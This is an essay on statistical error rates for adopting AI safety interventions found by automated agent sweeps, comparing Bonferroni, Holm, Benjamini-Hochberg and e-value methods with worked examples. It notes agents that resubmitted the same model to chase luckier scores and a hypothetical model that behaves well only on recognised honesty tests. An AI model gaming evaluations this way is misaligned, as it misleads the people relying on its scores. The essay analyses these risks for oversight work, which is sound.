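# Which error rate should decide whether a safety intervention found by automated experiments is adopted

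## What an automated sweep produces and what is decided from it

Companies that build large AI models try to make them safer by changing how they train them, what data they use, or the instructions and software around the finished model. Each such change is an intervention. Testing one used to take a researcher days, because it meant finding an idea, writing the code, training a model, scoring it, and checking that nothing else broke. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) can now do all of this on their own. A sweep is a large set of experiments that agents run automatically, each testing one candidate intervention. For example, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported the best of roughly 150 methods that agents at the AI company Anthropic had tried.

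At the end of a sweep, someone has to decide which candidates to adopt. The scores are noisy, so some candidates near the top are there by luck, and the scores alone aren't enough to identify them. The risk of being misled by luck is small and familiar in a single experiment, but with 150 experiments, at least one candidate will almost certainly pass any ordinary threshold by luck. Statisticians have several ways of stating how much of this error a decision-maker should tolerate, and they lead to different choices. From the same results, someone may adopt three candidates under one rule and a dozen or more under another.

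### The numbers for each candidate

For each candidate the sweep returns an estimated effect, a standard error and a one-sided p-value.

The estimated effect is the candidate's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a rule for marking them) minus the score of the incumbent, the system the lab uses now. If the incumbent answers 50% of the questions honestly and the retrained candidate answers 57%, the estimated effect is 7 percentage points. The true effect, which can never be observed, is the average difference over an endless supply of similar questions and repeated training runs.

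The standard error measures how far an estimate typically lands from the true value. For one model's score on N questions, with a fraction p of them right, it is √(p(1 − p)/N). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a model that gets half of 164 questions right, for which the standard error is 4 points. When a lab compares two such models and treats their scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 6 points, because both scores are noisy. But if both models answer the same questions, a hard question tends to be hard for both. Taking the difference question by question removes this shared variation and lowers the standard error to about 4 points. Also averaging several answers to each question lowers it to 1 or 2. To pass a conventional two-sided 5% test, a lab that treats the scores as unrelated therefore needs a gap of 11 points, while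 a lab that pairs and averages needs 2 to 4. Whether an intervention is judged to work thus depends a good deal on how the lab samples answers and compares scores.

Training adds noise too, because two training runs with the same intervention but different random seeds produce slightly different models. A lab that adopts an intervention will train with it again, so the standard error should cover variation between training runs as well as between questions. One training run per candidate isn't enough on its own to estimate the variation between runs.

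A candidate's p-value is calculated on the assumption that the candidate is null, meaning that its true effect is zero, or no better than a margin the lab states beforehand. The margin is useful in safety work because a gain of a tenth of a point may be real and still too small to justify adoption. Sarkar (2006), in *False Discovery and False Nondiscovery Rates in Single-Step Multiple Testing Procedures*, uses this one-sided form, in which each null hypothesis is that the effect is no greater than a given value, so harmful candidates also count as null.

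The one-sided p-value is the probability that a candidate with a true effect exactly at the margin would show an estimate at least as large as the observed one. With the margin at zero, an estimate 1.645 standard errors above zero has a p-value of 0.05, and one 2.49 standard errors above zero has a p-value of about 0.006. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that a null candidate's p-value falls at or below any level α with probability at most α, which is the formal property that matters in a sweep. A lab that passes every candidate with a p-value at or below 0.05 therefore passes, on average, at most one in twenty of the null candidates.

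This does not mean that a candidate which passed has a 5% chance of being null. One of the American Statistical Association's principles on p-values, listed in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016), excludes that reading. Another is that a p-value does not measure the size of an effect. A gain of 2 points with a standard error of 1 and a gain of 10 points with a standard error of 5 have the same p-value, 0.023, though a lab would value them very differently. Stephens's *False discovery rates* (2016) bases its method on the estimate and its standard error because together they retain information about precision that is lost in a p-value.

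### Adopting, deploying and publishing

Adopting an intervention means keeping it in the lab's own recipe for building models. Deploying it means shipping a model made with it to users. Publishing it means claiming to people outside the lab that it works.

A lab can do any of these without the others, and the mistakes have different consequences. A null candidate in the recipe wastes some computing and makes the recipe harder to understand, but the lab can remove the candidate next month. A deployed change that does damage harms users, perhaps before anyone at the lab notices. Publishing a false result leads other researchers to build on an effect that doesn't exist, and they may never hear about the other 149 candidates.

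A published result can also be sound and still give a lab no reason to adopt the method. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes methods that agents found for training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. One method recovered 78% of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels. When the researchers tried the same idea with Anthropic's production infrastructure, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. The claim about small research models can still be correct, but it doesn't settle whether the method should be used to train a large one.

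### Counting errors in a sweep of 150

The example here is one sweep of 150 candidates with independent errors, which stays fixed while the rule for choosing from it changes. Of the candidates, 135 have no effect and 15 have a true effect of 2.49 standard errors. If the benchmark has 200 questions (about the average in the experiments of Chen and colleagues), the incumbent gets half of them right, and the lab pairs the scores, one standard error is roughly 3.5 percentage points, so an intervention that works adds nearly 9.

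Suppose the lab adopts every candidate with a one-sided p-value of 0.05 or less and makes no adjustment for the number of tests. Each null candidate has a 5% chance of passing, so the expected number of null candidates adopted is 135 × 0.05 = 6.75. A working candidate's estimate is expected to be 2.49 standard errors above zero and needs to reach 1.645, so the candidate passes unless chance lowers the estimate by more than 0.845 standard errors. It passes 80% of the time, so the expected number of working candidates adopted is 15 × 0.80 = 12. The table below uses the layout from *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995), with candidates in place of hypotheses and the expected numbers for this sweep in brackets.

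| | Not adopted | Adopted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null candidates | U (128.25) | V (6.75) | m₀ (135) |
| Candidates that work | T (3) | S (12) | m − m₀ (15) |
| Total | m − R (131.25) | R (18.75) | m (150) |

The lab sees only the bottom row. It knows that it tested m candidates and adopted R of them. It does not know V, the number of false adoptions, even after the sweep is over. Each of the four criteria is a way to make a decision without knowing V:

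- The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability of making at least one false adoption, P(V ≥ 1).
- The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of adoptions that are false, E(V/R), where the share is zero if the lab adopts nothing.
- The rate of errors of sign rests on the local false sign rate, which is the probability, given a candidate's result, that its true effect does not have the sign claimed for it.
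- Expected loss is the average, over the true effects that a candidate might have, of a number that states how bad the lab's decision would be in each case.

A lab can control the FWER or the FDR using only the p-values. To calculate the sign rate or expected loss, it also needs a prior, which is a distribution of true effects that the lab either assumes before it sees the results or estimates from the whole sweep.

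Under the unadjusted rule, 6.75 of the 18.75 expected adoptions are false, or 36%. The chance of at least one false adoption is 1 − 0.95¹³⁵, or 0.999. The largest estimate in the sweep will also tend to overstate its candidate's true effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse. The 5% threshold limits expected false adoptions as a share of the candidates tested, not of those adopted. As Benjamini and Hochberg note, it keeps the expected value of V/m at or below 0.05, and here that value is 0.045.

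Strictly, 36% is the ratio of two expected counts, E(V)/E(R), while the FDR is the expectation of the ratio V/R, which is 35%. The difference is negligible here, but Benjamini and Hochberg preferred the FDR because E(V)/E(R) equals 1 whenever every candidate in a sweep is null, so no threshold can control it. The FDR avoids this by counting the ratio as zero in sweeps where the lab adopts nothing.

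*An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) also arrives at 36% for ordinary experiments, under the same assumption that one tested effect in ten is real. Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015) objected in *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’* that the result depends on this assumption. If 55% of the tested effects are real, the false share at the same threshold drops to about 5%. Weak experiments raise it. In *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* the false share is 60% when one effect in ten is real and a real effect has only a 30% chance of passing. Agents with better ideas therefore lower the false share without any change of threshold, and a smaller benchmark raises it. Better ideas barely change the FWER. With 55% of the 150 candidates working, the chance of at least one false adoption is still 0.97.

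The example is pessimistic in assuming that all 135 null candidates have exactly zero effect. Some real interventions will make the model worse, and those pass less than 5% of the time. Sarkar proves that, for rules with a fixed cut-off and under fairly general conditions, the FDR falls as true effects move away from the boundary.

### Shared errors and imperfect measures

Independence is a simplifying assumption that real sweeps violate. All 150 candidates typically face the same questions, and the lab compares them all with one measured score for the incumbent. If that score happens to be low, all 150 estimated improvements rise together. Madras and colleagues expect hypotheses about a model's behaviour to be correlated in arbitrary ways. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) add in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automation is another source of correlation, because agents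 with shared weights and training data produce more correlated research than separate humans do.

Correlation leaves the expected number of false adoptions at 6.75 but can greatly change the other figures. In the extreme case, all 150 candidates share a single error. One sweep in twenty then adopts all 150, including the 135 null candidates, and the other nineteen adopt no null candidates. The chance of any false adoption falls from 0.999 to 0.05, and the FDR falls to 4.5%, while the ratio of expected counts stays at 36%. Real sweeps presumably lie between this case and independence, but it's hard to say where without measuring the correlation.

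The standard errors may be wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluation pipelines for language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the sweep's standard errors were that far off, a nominal 5% threshold would pass between a sixth and a quarter of null candidates, and the sweep of 150 would yield 22 to 34 false adoptions instead of 6.75. A lab with this problem would gain more from fixing its standard errors than from choosing carefully among the four criteria.

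A deeper limit is that all four criteria deal only with chance errors in what the benchmark measures, not with whether the benchmark tracks safety. Suppose an intervention teaches a model to recognise honesty tests and to behave well only on those. Its effect on the benchmark is large and repeatable, so the counting table includes it among the candidates that work, although the model is no more honest with users than before. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research has to aim at proxies of this kind, and Chen and colleagues describe their own evaluations as only proxies for misbehaviour in deployment. More test questions would shrink the standard error, but they would only make the lab surer of the effect on the proxy. In principle, a lab could include in its loss function the probability that the benchmark does not track safety, but the sweep cannot supply that probability.

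## The case for controlling the chance of any false adoption

The statistician John Tukey made the case for the familywise error rate in a 1953 monograph that circulated only in mimeographed copies. *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Multiple Comparisons* (Benjamini and Braun, 2002) retells one of its examples, in which a researcher runs 250 independent tests at the 5% level and finds 18 significant results. That is not many more than the 12.5 that chance alone would produce on average. Tukey wanted the error rate to apply to the whole set of claims that a researcher makes together, which statisticians call the family.

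### Claims that fail together

Suppose a lab adopts five interventions from a sweep, each meant to close a different route to misuse, and tells a regulator that all five work. If one has no effect, that statement is false and one route stays open, however well the other four perform. The lab therefore wants a method that controls the FWER at a level α. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, states that with any such method, every adoption is a true discovery with probability at least 1 − α.

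The lab needs this guarantee because it picked the stack after seeing the results. If it had named the five interventions beforehand and planned to make its claim only if all five passed, an ordinary 5% test on each would be enough. The claim could be wrong only if a null intervention passed its own test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. But any of the 135 null candidates in our sweep of 150 could have got into a stack made up of whatever passed.

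Hemerik warns that the guarantee covers all sweeps, including those in which the lab adopts nothing, and does not hold for just the sweeps in which it adopts something. If all 150 candidates were null, the lab would adopt nothing in at least 95% of sweeps, and in the rest every adoption would be false. So a lab that doubts its agents had any good ideas shouldn't be 95% confident in the one candidate that passed.

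### Bonferroni, Šidák and Holm

The simplest way to control the FWER is the Bonferroni method, which divides α by the number of candidates m and adopts those with a p-value of α/m or less. The proof takes one line. With m₀ null candidates,

FWER = P(some null candidate has p ≤ α/m) ≤ m₀ × α/m ≤ α.

The first inequality holds because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (Boole's inequality). In our sweep, the bound is 135 × 0.05/150 = 0.045.

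The proof doesn't assume independence, which is useful because the candidates in a sweep are tested on the same questions against the same incumbent. But strong positive correlation makes the method stricter than necessary. If all 150 candidates shared a single error, the FWER would be 0.033%, far below the 5% the lab was willing to accept. For positively correlated tests, Hemerik points to resampling methods such as maxT, which estimate from the data how large the largest null result tends to be.

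Šidák's version assumes the p-values are independent and solves for the threshold exactly. The chance that none of m null candidates passes at a threshold c is (1 − c)ᵐ, so the lab sets c = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m). For 150 candidates that is 0.000342, only slightly above Bonferroni's 0.000333. Hemerik cautions that the method can exceed its stated error rate when p-values are negatively correlated.

Holm's procedure improves on Bonferroni without any new assumption. The lab sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/m, the second with α/(m − 1), the third with α/(m − 2), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. For example, five candidates might have p-values of 0.010, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.245, which come from an exercise by Hemerik. With α = 0.05, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.01, so only the first candidate passes. Under Holm, the second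 also passes because its threshold is 0.0125, and the procedure stops at the third because 0.025 is above 0.0167.

By Boole's inequality, the p-values of all m₀ null candidates are above α/m₀ with probability at least 1 − α. When they are, Holm's procedure adopts none of these candidates, because its threshold is at most α/m₀ while all m₀ are still waiting. The chance of any false adoption is therefore at most α. Boole's inequality holds under any dependence among the p-values, and *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives robustness to such dependence as Holm's main property.

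Holm adopts everything that Bonferroni does, so a lab has no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni. But the two hardly differ in a sweep where few candidates work. Even after adopting all 15 working candidates, Holm would have raised the threshold only from 0.00033 to 0.00037. When Hemerik tested 279 possible predictors of house prices, both methods selected the same 36.

All of these methods give strong control, meaning that the FWER stays at or below α however many candidates work (for Šidák, given independence). Weak control limits the FWER only when every candidate is null, so it is of very little use to a lab that expects some candidates to work. For example, a lab might first check whether the smallest p-value in the sweep is below 0.05/150 and, if it is, adopt every candidate with a p-value of 0.05 or less. When all candidates are null, this rule makes a false adoption in at most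 5% of sweeps. In our sweep, the 15 working candidates cause the first check to be passed about 95% of the time, and the lab then adopts nearly seven null candidates on average.

### What the guarantee costs

At a threshold of 0.05/150, or 0.00033, an estimate has to be 3.40 standard errors above zero instead of 1.645. With 200 questions, that is a gain of about 12 percentage points instead of 6. A working candidate's true effect is only 2.49 standard errors, so it passes only if chance raises its estimate by at least 0.91 standard errors. The power, which is the chance that a working candidate passes, falls from 80% to about 18%. The lab can expect about 2.7 true adoptions and 0.05 false ones, compared with 12 and 6.75 under the unadjusted rule. It loses about nine interventions that work in order to avoid about seven that don't. The estimated gain of each working candidate it adopts will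 also be at least 3 points higher than the true gain.

The lab could restore power to 80% by collecting more data. For that, the true effect must be about 4.24 standard errors, which takes 2.9 times as many questions, or roughly 580 per candidate. If training noise matters, the lab also needs more training runs.

The guarantee is also fragile because it depends on the far tail of the error distribution. If standard errors were 40 to 60% too small, as Messing found, a threshold of 0.00033 would pass between 2% and 9% of null candidates, and the expected number of false adoptions would rise from 0.05 to between 3 and 12.

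### Whether to adjust at all

The best-known objection comes from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). Rothman argued that reducing false positives means missing more real effects, and that scientists shouldn't penalise themselves for following leads that may turn out wrong. He also argued that the theory behind routine adjustment relies on a "universal null hypothesis", that chance is the first explanation for any observation, whereas empirical research assumes that nature follows regular laws.

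In a later reply, Frane points out that Bonferroni's method gives strong control, so its bound doesn't depend on every null hypothesis being true. The bound therefore still holds in our sweep, where 15 candidates work. The method also limits the expected number of false adoptions, which is a stricter standard than limiting the chance of any false adoption (the FWER).

Rothman's point about leads is harder to dismiss, but its strength depends on how many leads there are. Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, contrast epidemiology, where adjustment is still rare, with genetics. Geneticists spent years trying to replicate false leads about single genes. When they began testing millions of genetic variants at once, they accepted a Bonferroni threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ with little dispute. An automated sweep is more like genetics, because agents can produce more leads than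 anyone has time to follow.

A lab can also use a loose threshold to choose which candidates to retest and a strict one to decide which to adopt. Suppose it retests the 19 or so candidates that pass at 0.05, using 600 fresh questions for each. The second stage then has 19 tests, so the threshold is 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. About 11 of the 12 working candidates that passed the first stage will pass again, and the chance of any false adoption is still at most 5%. The two stages use about 41,000 questions, while testing all 150 candidates on 580 questions each would use 87,000. Much of the power lost under the strict threshold therefore comes from using the same data to explore and to adopt.

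Rubin (2024) argues in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* that adjustment is necessary only for a joint claim that rests on at least one test passing, such as "one of these three methods reduces deception". If a researcher instead draws a separate conclusion about each hypothesis, the chance of wrongly rejecting any particular true null stays at 5%, even with millions of tests. The arithmetic is right, and the argument applies to a lab that wants a verdict on one method it had already planned to use. It doesn't apply to the stack of adopted methods, because "everything we adopted works" is a claim about the whole list, which the lab compiled from the tests that passed.

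I think Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2021) make the most serious objection, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*. Running more tests raises the chance of at least one error, but so does making more decisions of any kind, and this doesn't show that each decision should change. A doctor with a thousand patients will make more mistakes than a doctor with ten, but that is no reason to change how any one patient is treated. Their own case for adjusting is based on the cost of research.

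The answer depends on how the harms from false adoptions combine. If each false adoption does separate damage, the number of other candidates in the sweep is no reason in itself to judge any one candidate more strictly. If the first false adoption does all the damage, as in the claim to the regulator, the risk from each candidate has to shrink as the number of candidates grows. The FWER fits only the second situation, because under it one false adoption is as bad as ten.

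### What counts as a family

Every threshold above depends on m, and it's often unclear what m should be. Pawitan and Sjölander describe a cancer drug study that compared ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value, for a measure of how well patients function, was 0.007, which becomes 0.07 after multiplying by ten and is no longer significant. If the researchers gave the data for that measure alone to another group, the second group would run only one test and could call the same result significant. In *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, Perneger considers the method's main weakness to be that the interpretation of a finding depends on how many other tests someone performed.

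This problem arises easily in an automated sweep, where the threshold depends on which methods are counted as one family. Chen and colleagues worked on ten alignment failures, with from 44 methods (for reward hacking) to 221 (for sycophancy) on each, and they count 1,601 methods across all runs. A family of 150 gives a threshold of 0.00033, while a family of 1,601 gives 0.000031, about ten times lower. Under the lower threshold, our sweep would yield about one working intervention instead of 2.7. If each failure is its own family, a p-value of 0.0005 meets the threshold for a reward-hacking method but not for a sycophancy method.

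Even the number of tests, m, is open to argument. The researchers flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score. Each resubmission is another chance for noise to pass the threshold, so a lab that counts only distinct ideas will set m too low.

A lab that chooses the family of tests after seeing the results can usually find one that gives the answer it wants. *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) lists this freedom as one reason corrections work badly in biology. Benjamini and Braun report that Tukey thought sensible control depends on choosing the family to suit the aim of the analysis. For adoption, I take this to mean that the family should include every candidate that could have ended up in the claim. If the lab will claim only that its chosen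 deception methods work, the family is all the deception methods it tried. If it will claim that a stack covering all ten failures works, the family is everything it tried for any of them. Geneticists do something similar to the first case when they apply their threshold separately to each trait, however many traits they study.

The choice of family matters less than the tenfold gap suggests if the lab can collect more data. Restoring 80% power takes about 760 questions per candidate with a family of 1,601, compared with 580 for a family of 150. The lab can also divide its 5% unequally among candidates if it does so before seeing results. If it reserves half for the ten candidates it considers most promising, each of those gets a threshold of 0.0025 and has a 38% chance of passing if it works. For each of the other 140, that chance falls to 14%.

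A research programme that never stops has no final number of tests, m. However, *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how to spread one error budget over a whole run of adoptions.

### Which safety decisions need it

*Co-Developing Causal Graphs with Domain Experts Guided by Weighted FDR-Adjusted p-values* (Kling, 2024) reserves familywise control for settings where any false discovery is very harmful. A stack of safeguards is such a setting if each one covers a threat that the others don't. If the safeguards overlap, so that an attack has to get past all of them, one ineffective safeguard does much less harm and familywise control matters less.

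Controlling the chance of any false adoption also makes sense when a lab is replacing safeguards that already work. Suppose a lab tests cheaper substitutes for several existing filters and will drop each filter whose substitute seems nearly as good. A null candidate is then a substitute that is worse than the old filter by more than a stated margin, and adopting it removes protection that users had. This error rate also suits measures that a lab relies on when it releases a model's weights, since the lab can't recall the weights afterwards.

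Controlling the chance of any false adoption is less valuable for most decisions after a sweep. A lab can remove null changes from its training recipe later, and Bonferroni would keep them out only by also excluding most of the changes that would have made its models safer. The guarantee is worth even less for a shortlist, because the lab will test those candidates again.

Tukey came to a similar view in the 1990s, while comparing US states and working on large plant-breeding experiments. Benjamini and Braun quote a late paper in which he and a co-author describe unadjusted testing as "too soft" and simultaneous control as "too severe". By 1993 he was trying the false discovery rate on both sets of data.

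## The case for controlling the share of adoptions that are false

When Benjamini and Hochberg introduced the false discovery rate, they thought the number of errors should count, not only whether there were any, and that each error does less harm when there are more findings. One useless intervention is a minor problem if the lab adopted twenty, but a more serious one if it adopted two, because then half of its adoptions are useless.

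### What false leads cost

Their clearest case is screening, for example when a company tests many chemicals as possible drugs. The company wants a long list of candidates, but if too many are false leads, the confirmatory phase is a waste of effort. The same holds for a lab that puts every intervention it adopts through an expensive full-scale training run. If each run costs the same, the FDR is the expected share of that budget spent on interventions that do nothing. Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2023), in *The edge of discovery*, quote a 2003 description of the FDR as "the proportion of the investment that is about to be wasted on false leads". With no adjustment, the sweep of 150 wastes about 36% of the budget. A lab that holds the FDR at 10% accepts one wasted run for every nine useful ones.

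A second case is an overall verdict based on many findings. If a lab claims that its new training recipe is safer overall, and ten adopted changes support the claim, one false one among them hardly matters. But Benjamini and Hochberg left the choice of a single winner from several competing treatments to familywise control, because the false share of one adoption can only be zero or one.

The FDR is never higher than the FWER, because the false share V/R is at most 1 and is zero unless the lab makes a false adoption. When every candidate is null, the two rates are equal, so a lab that controls the FDR at 10% also has weak control of the FWER at 10%.

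### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a target level q and sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with q/m, the second smallest with 2q/m, and in general the i-th smallest with iq/m.
3. Find the largest i for which the p-value is at or below iq/m, and adopt that candidate and all those with smaller p-values.

The five p-values used above for Holm's procedure were 0.010, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.245. With q = 0.05, their Benjamini-Hochberg thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is the last to meet its threshold, so the lab adopts three candidates, compared with two under Holm and one under Bonferroni. If the smallest p-value had been 0.011, Holm's procedure would have stopped at the first step and the lab would have adopted nothing. Under Benjamini-Hochberg the lab would still adopt three,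 because the procedure includes every candidate up to the last one that meets its threshold, even if an earlier one misses.

The procedure in effect applies a single threshold t to all m candidates. At most mt null candidates are expected to pass it, so if R candidates pass in all, mt/R is a cautious estimate of the false share. The procedure controls that share by choosing the largest t for which the estimate is no more than q. In the sweep of 150, a threshold of 0.05 passes 18.75 candidates on average, so the estimate is 150 × 0.05/18.75, or 40%, far above a target of 10%. The estimate falls to 15% at a threshold of 0.01 and to 10% at about 0.005, where the lab adopts about 7 working candidates and 0.7 null ones. Bonferroni at 5% yields 2.7 working candidates.

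The actual FDR is 9% rather than 10%, because with independent tests it equals q times the proportion of null candidates, here 90%. This is an average over sweeps. At this threshold, the lab adopts about eight interventions per sweep. It makes at least one false adoption in about half of all sweeps, and two or more in roughly one sweep in six.

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated the gain with a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. The trial included 15 comparisons of what happened after treatment began, with no adjustment for their number, and its claim of lower mortality was based on a p-value of 0.0095. Three other findings met Bonferroni's threshold for 15 tests, 0.0033, but mortality did not. Under their procedure, mortality had the fourth smallest p-value and so had to meet a threshold of 4 × 0.05/15, or 0.013, which it did. In their simulations, the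 advantage over Bonferroni grew with the number of real effects. With 32 real effects of varied size and no nulls, power was 42% under Bonferroni and 65% under their procedure.

*A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (2026) presents a version of the procedure that has the same guarantee, never rejects fewer hypotheses than the original, and sometimes rejects more.

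Standard errors that are too small can push the share of false adoptions far above its target. If they were 40 to 60% too small, as Messing found, a nominal 10% target would give batches in which roughly half to two thirds of the adoptions were false. Each null candidate that is adopted raises R, which loosens the threshold for the next.

### Dependence and e-values

The 1995 proof assumed independent tests. Later work extended the guarantee to a form of positive dependence, which includes one-sided tests on positively correlated normal estimates. Estimates are correlated in this way when the interventions are all compared with the same measurement of the incumbent.

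The guarantee weakens if the dependence could take any form. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) gives the known upper bound on the FDR in that case, which is q multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For 150 candidates the multiplier is 5.6. A lab that wants to keep the FDR to 10% under any dependence must therefore run the procedure at 1.8%, which lowers its expected true adoptions from 7 to between 2 and 3. Bonferroni yields about as many, so most of the reason for switching to the FDR disappears.

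Wang and Ramdas avoid the penalty by replacing p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the candidate is null. It can be pictured as the money someone holds after betting $1 against the claim that the candidate does nothing, on terms that make no profit on average if the claim is true. If they end up with at least $20, either the candidate works or they had luck that occurs at most one time in twenty.

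E-values suit agents that test in stages. An agent can try a candidate on 50 questions, look at the result, decide to run 50 more, and multiply the two e-values. The product is still an e-value as long as the second one is valid given the first result. An ordinary p-value is no longer valid if the agent decides whether to continue after seeing the result.

The e-BH procedure adapts the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to e-values. With m candidates and target α, the lab finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least m/(αk), and adopts the top k. In a sweep of 150 candidates with a 10% target, a candidate adopted alone must have an e-value of at least 1,500, while seven adopted together must each have at least about 214.

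The proof is short. If the lab adopts R candidates, each has an e-value of at least m/(αR), which rearranges to 1/R ≤ αe/m. Each false adoption adds 1/R to the false share, so

false share ≤ sum over null candidates of αe/m.

Each null e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected share of adoptions that are false is at most αm₀/m. This bound holds however the e-values depend on one another, because the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations.

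e-BH has less power than the original Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Even if the lab used the likelihood ratio for the true effect of 2.49 standard errors as its e-value, e-BH at 10% would yield fewer than two adoptions on average in the sweep of 150. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) observes that e-BH often has an FDR far below its target. Two methods can recover some of the lost power. Wang and Ramdas multiply e-values by a boosting factor when the null distribution is known, and *Bringing closure to FDR control* (2025) gives a refined e-BH that is at least as powerful in every case. But a lab that has trustworthy p-values and believes its correlations are positive has little reason to switch from the original procedure.

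### Agents that report patterns in a model's behaviour

The best evidence of what happens without such control comes from a related task. Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied agents that search for patterns in another model's behaviour, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English or drawing mostly right-handed people. The agents proposed patterns, queried the model, and decided for themselves which were real. To estimate how many of the reported patterns were false, the researchers retested each one with 100 new queries.

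Across five tasks, the methods had false discovery rates between about 0.4 and 0.95, so at the upper end nearly everything the agents reported was false. None of these methods used a statistical test, so the results are more useful for judging the risk of trusting an agent's judgement than for choosing between error rates. A lab would run the same risk if it let agents pick the best interventions from a sweep by reading the results.

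The researchers then spent half of each method's query budget on finding patterns and half on testing them, converted the p-values to e-values, and applied e-BH with a target FDR of 0.1. The FDR fell to about 0.1, though it stayed higher on some tasks. The same budget produced 36% fewer true discoveries on average.

Part of that loss comes from having to fix the number of hypotheses in advance. If a lab allows for 1,000 and the agents test only 250, every e-value has to be four times as large as if the lab had allowed for 250. The e-BH proof relies on the number being fixed, so it doesn't cover using the actual number afterwards. If an agent could stop proposing hypotheses once a null one had a lucky streak, the number tested would depend on luck.

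DISCO, the researchers' own method, limits what the agent sees so that the final e-BH step can safely use the number of hypotheses the agent actually tested. In each round, the agent picks a new or earlier hypothesis, runs a batch of queries and multiplies the result into that hypothesis's running e-value. A hypothesis is closed once its e-value reaches 50 or it has had three rounds. When choosing what to test next, the agent sees only which broad band each e-value is in, and none of the model's answers. DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods that guarantee an FDR of at most 0.1, and its measured FDR stayed within that target. The guarantee doesn't cover cases where a null hypothesis reaches 50. In these experiments, the upper bound on the chance of that happening averaged about 3%.

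Related methods handle hypotheses that arrive one at a time. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses one to check for side effects. In *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, Sargsyan (2025) held the FDR near 1% in a simulation where it reached 41% with a fixed threshold of 5%.

### An average hides its weakest member

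The main objection to the FDR is that it describes a whole batch of interventions, while a lab could drop any one of them. Strong candidates can lower the average enough to admit weak ones that no one would adopt on their own evidence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this hitchhiking in *Generalized Boundary FDR Control under Arbitrary Dependence*. When they applied Benjamini-Hochberg at 20% to data from a gene-editing screen, they found that up to 8 of the last 10 discoveries could be false.

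The cause is the threshold, Rq/m, which rises with the number of adoptions. Finner and Roters pointed out in 2001 that an analyst can exploit this by adding hypotheses that are certain to pass (recounted in Mostow and Xiang, 2026, *Adaptive procedures for boundary FDR control*). Suppose a lab adds 20 interventions it already knows to work, each with a tiny p-value, to its sweep of 150. The threshold at 10% rises from 0.005 to about 0.019. The FDR for the whole batch is 8%, so the guarantee holds, but the lab now adopts about 2.6 null candidates instead of 0.7, and about a fifth of its adoptions from the original 150 are false. Agents that keep resubmitting variants of a method known to work would have much the same effect, even if nobody intended it.

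The problem also occurs without padding. Soloff and colleagues reran simulations from the 1995 paper and found settings in which the last discovery, the one with the largest p-value, was false more than 30% of the time while the FDR was held at 5%. With 64 tests, real effects in a quarter of them, and an FDR target of 20%, the last discovery was more likely to be false than true.

To judge a single candidate, a lab needs the local false discovery rate, the probability that the candidate is null given its own result. The usual definition supposes that each candidate is null with probability π₀ and that null p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Working candidates have p-values with density f₁, which is high near zero. Then

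local rate at p = π₀/(π₀ + (1 − π₀)f₁(p)).

In the sweep of 150, π₀ is 0.9. At the 10% threshold, near p = 0.005, the density f₁ is about 27, so a candidate that barely passes has a probability of about 0.9/(0.9 + 2.7), or 25%, of being null. This is its local rate, and it is higher than the 9% FDR of the whole adopted batch. For a candidate that barely passes an unadjusted 5% test, the probability is 77%.

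### Where to draw the line

The local rate leads directly to a rule for adoption. Let a true adoption be worth 1 and let a false one cost ω. If a candidate is null with probability ℓ, adopting it brings an expected gain of

(1 − ℓ) − ωℓ,

which is positive when ℓ is less than 1/(1 + ω). A lab should therefore adopt every candidate whose local rate is below 1/(1 + ω) and no others. If a false adoption costs three times what a true one brings, the cutoff is 25%.

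The table applies this rule to the sweep of 150, with expected numbers of adoptions.

| Cost ratio ω | Highest local rate worth adopting | p-value threshold | True adoptions | False adoptions | FDR of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.017 | 9.6 | 2.3 | 19% |
| 3 | 25% | 0.0051 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 9% |
| 9 | 10% | 0.0013 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 19 | 5% | 0.0005 | 3.1 | 0.06 | 2% |

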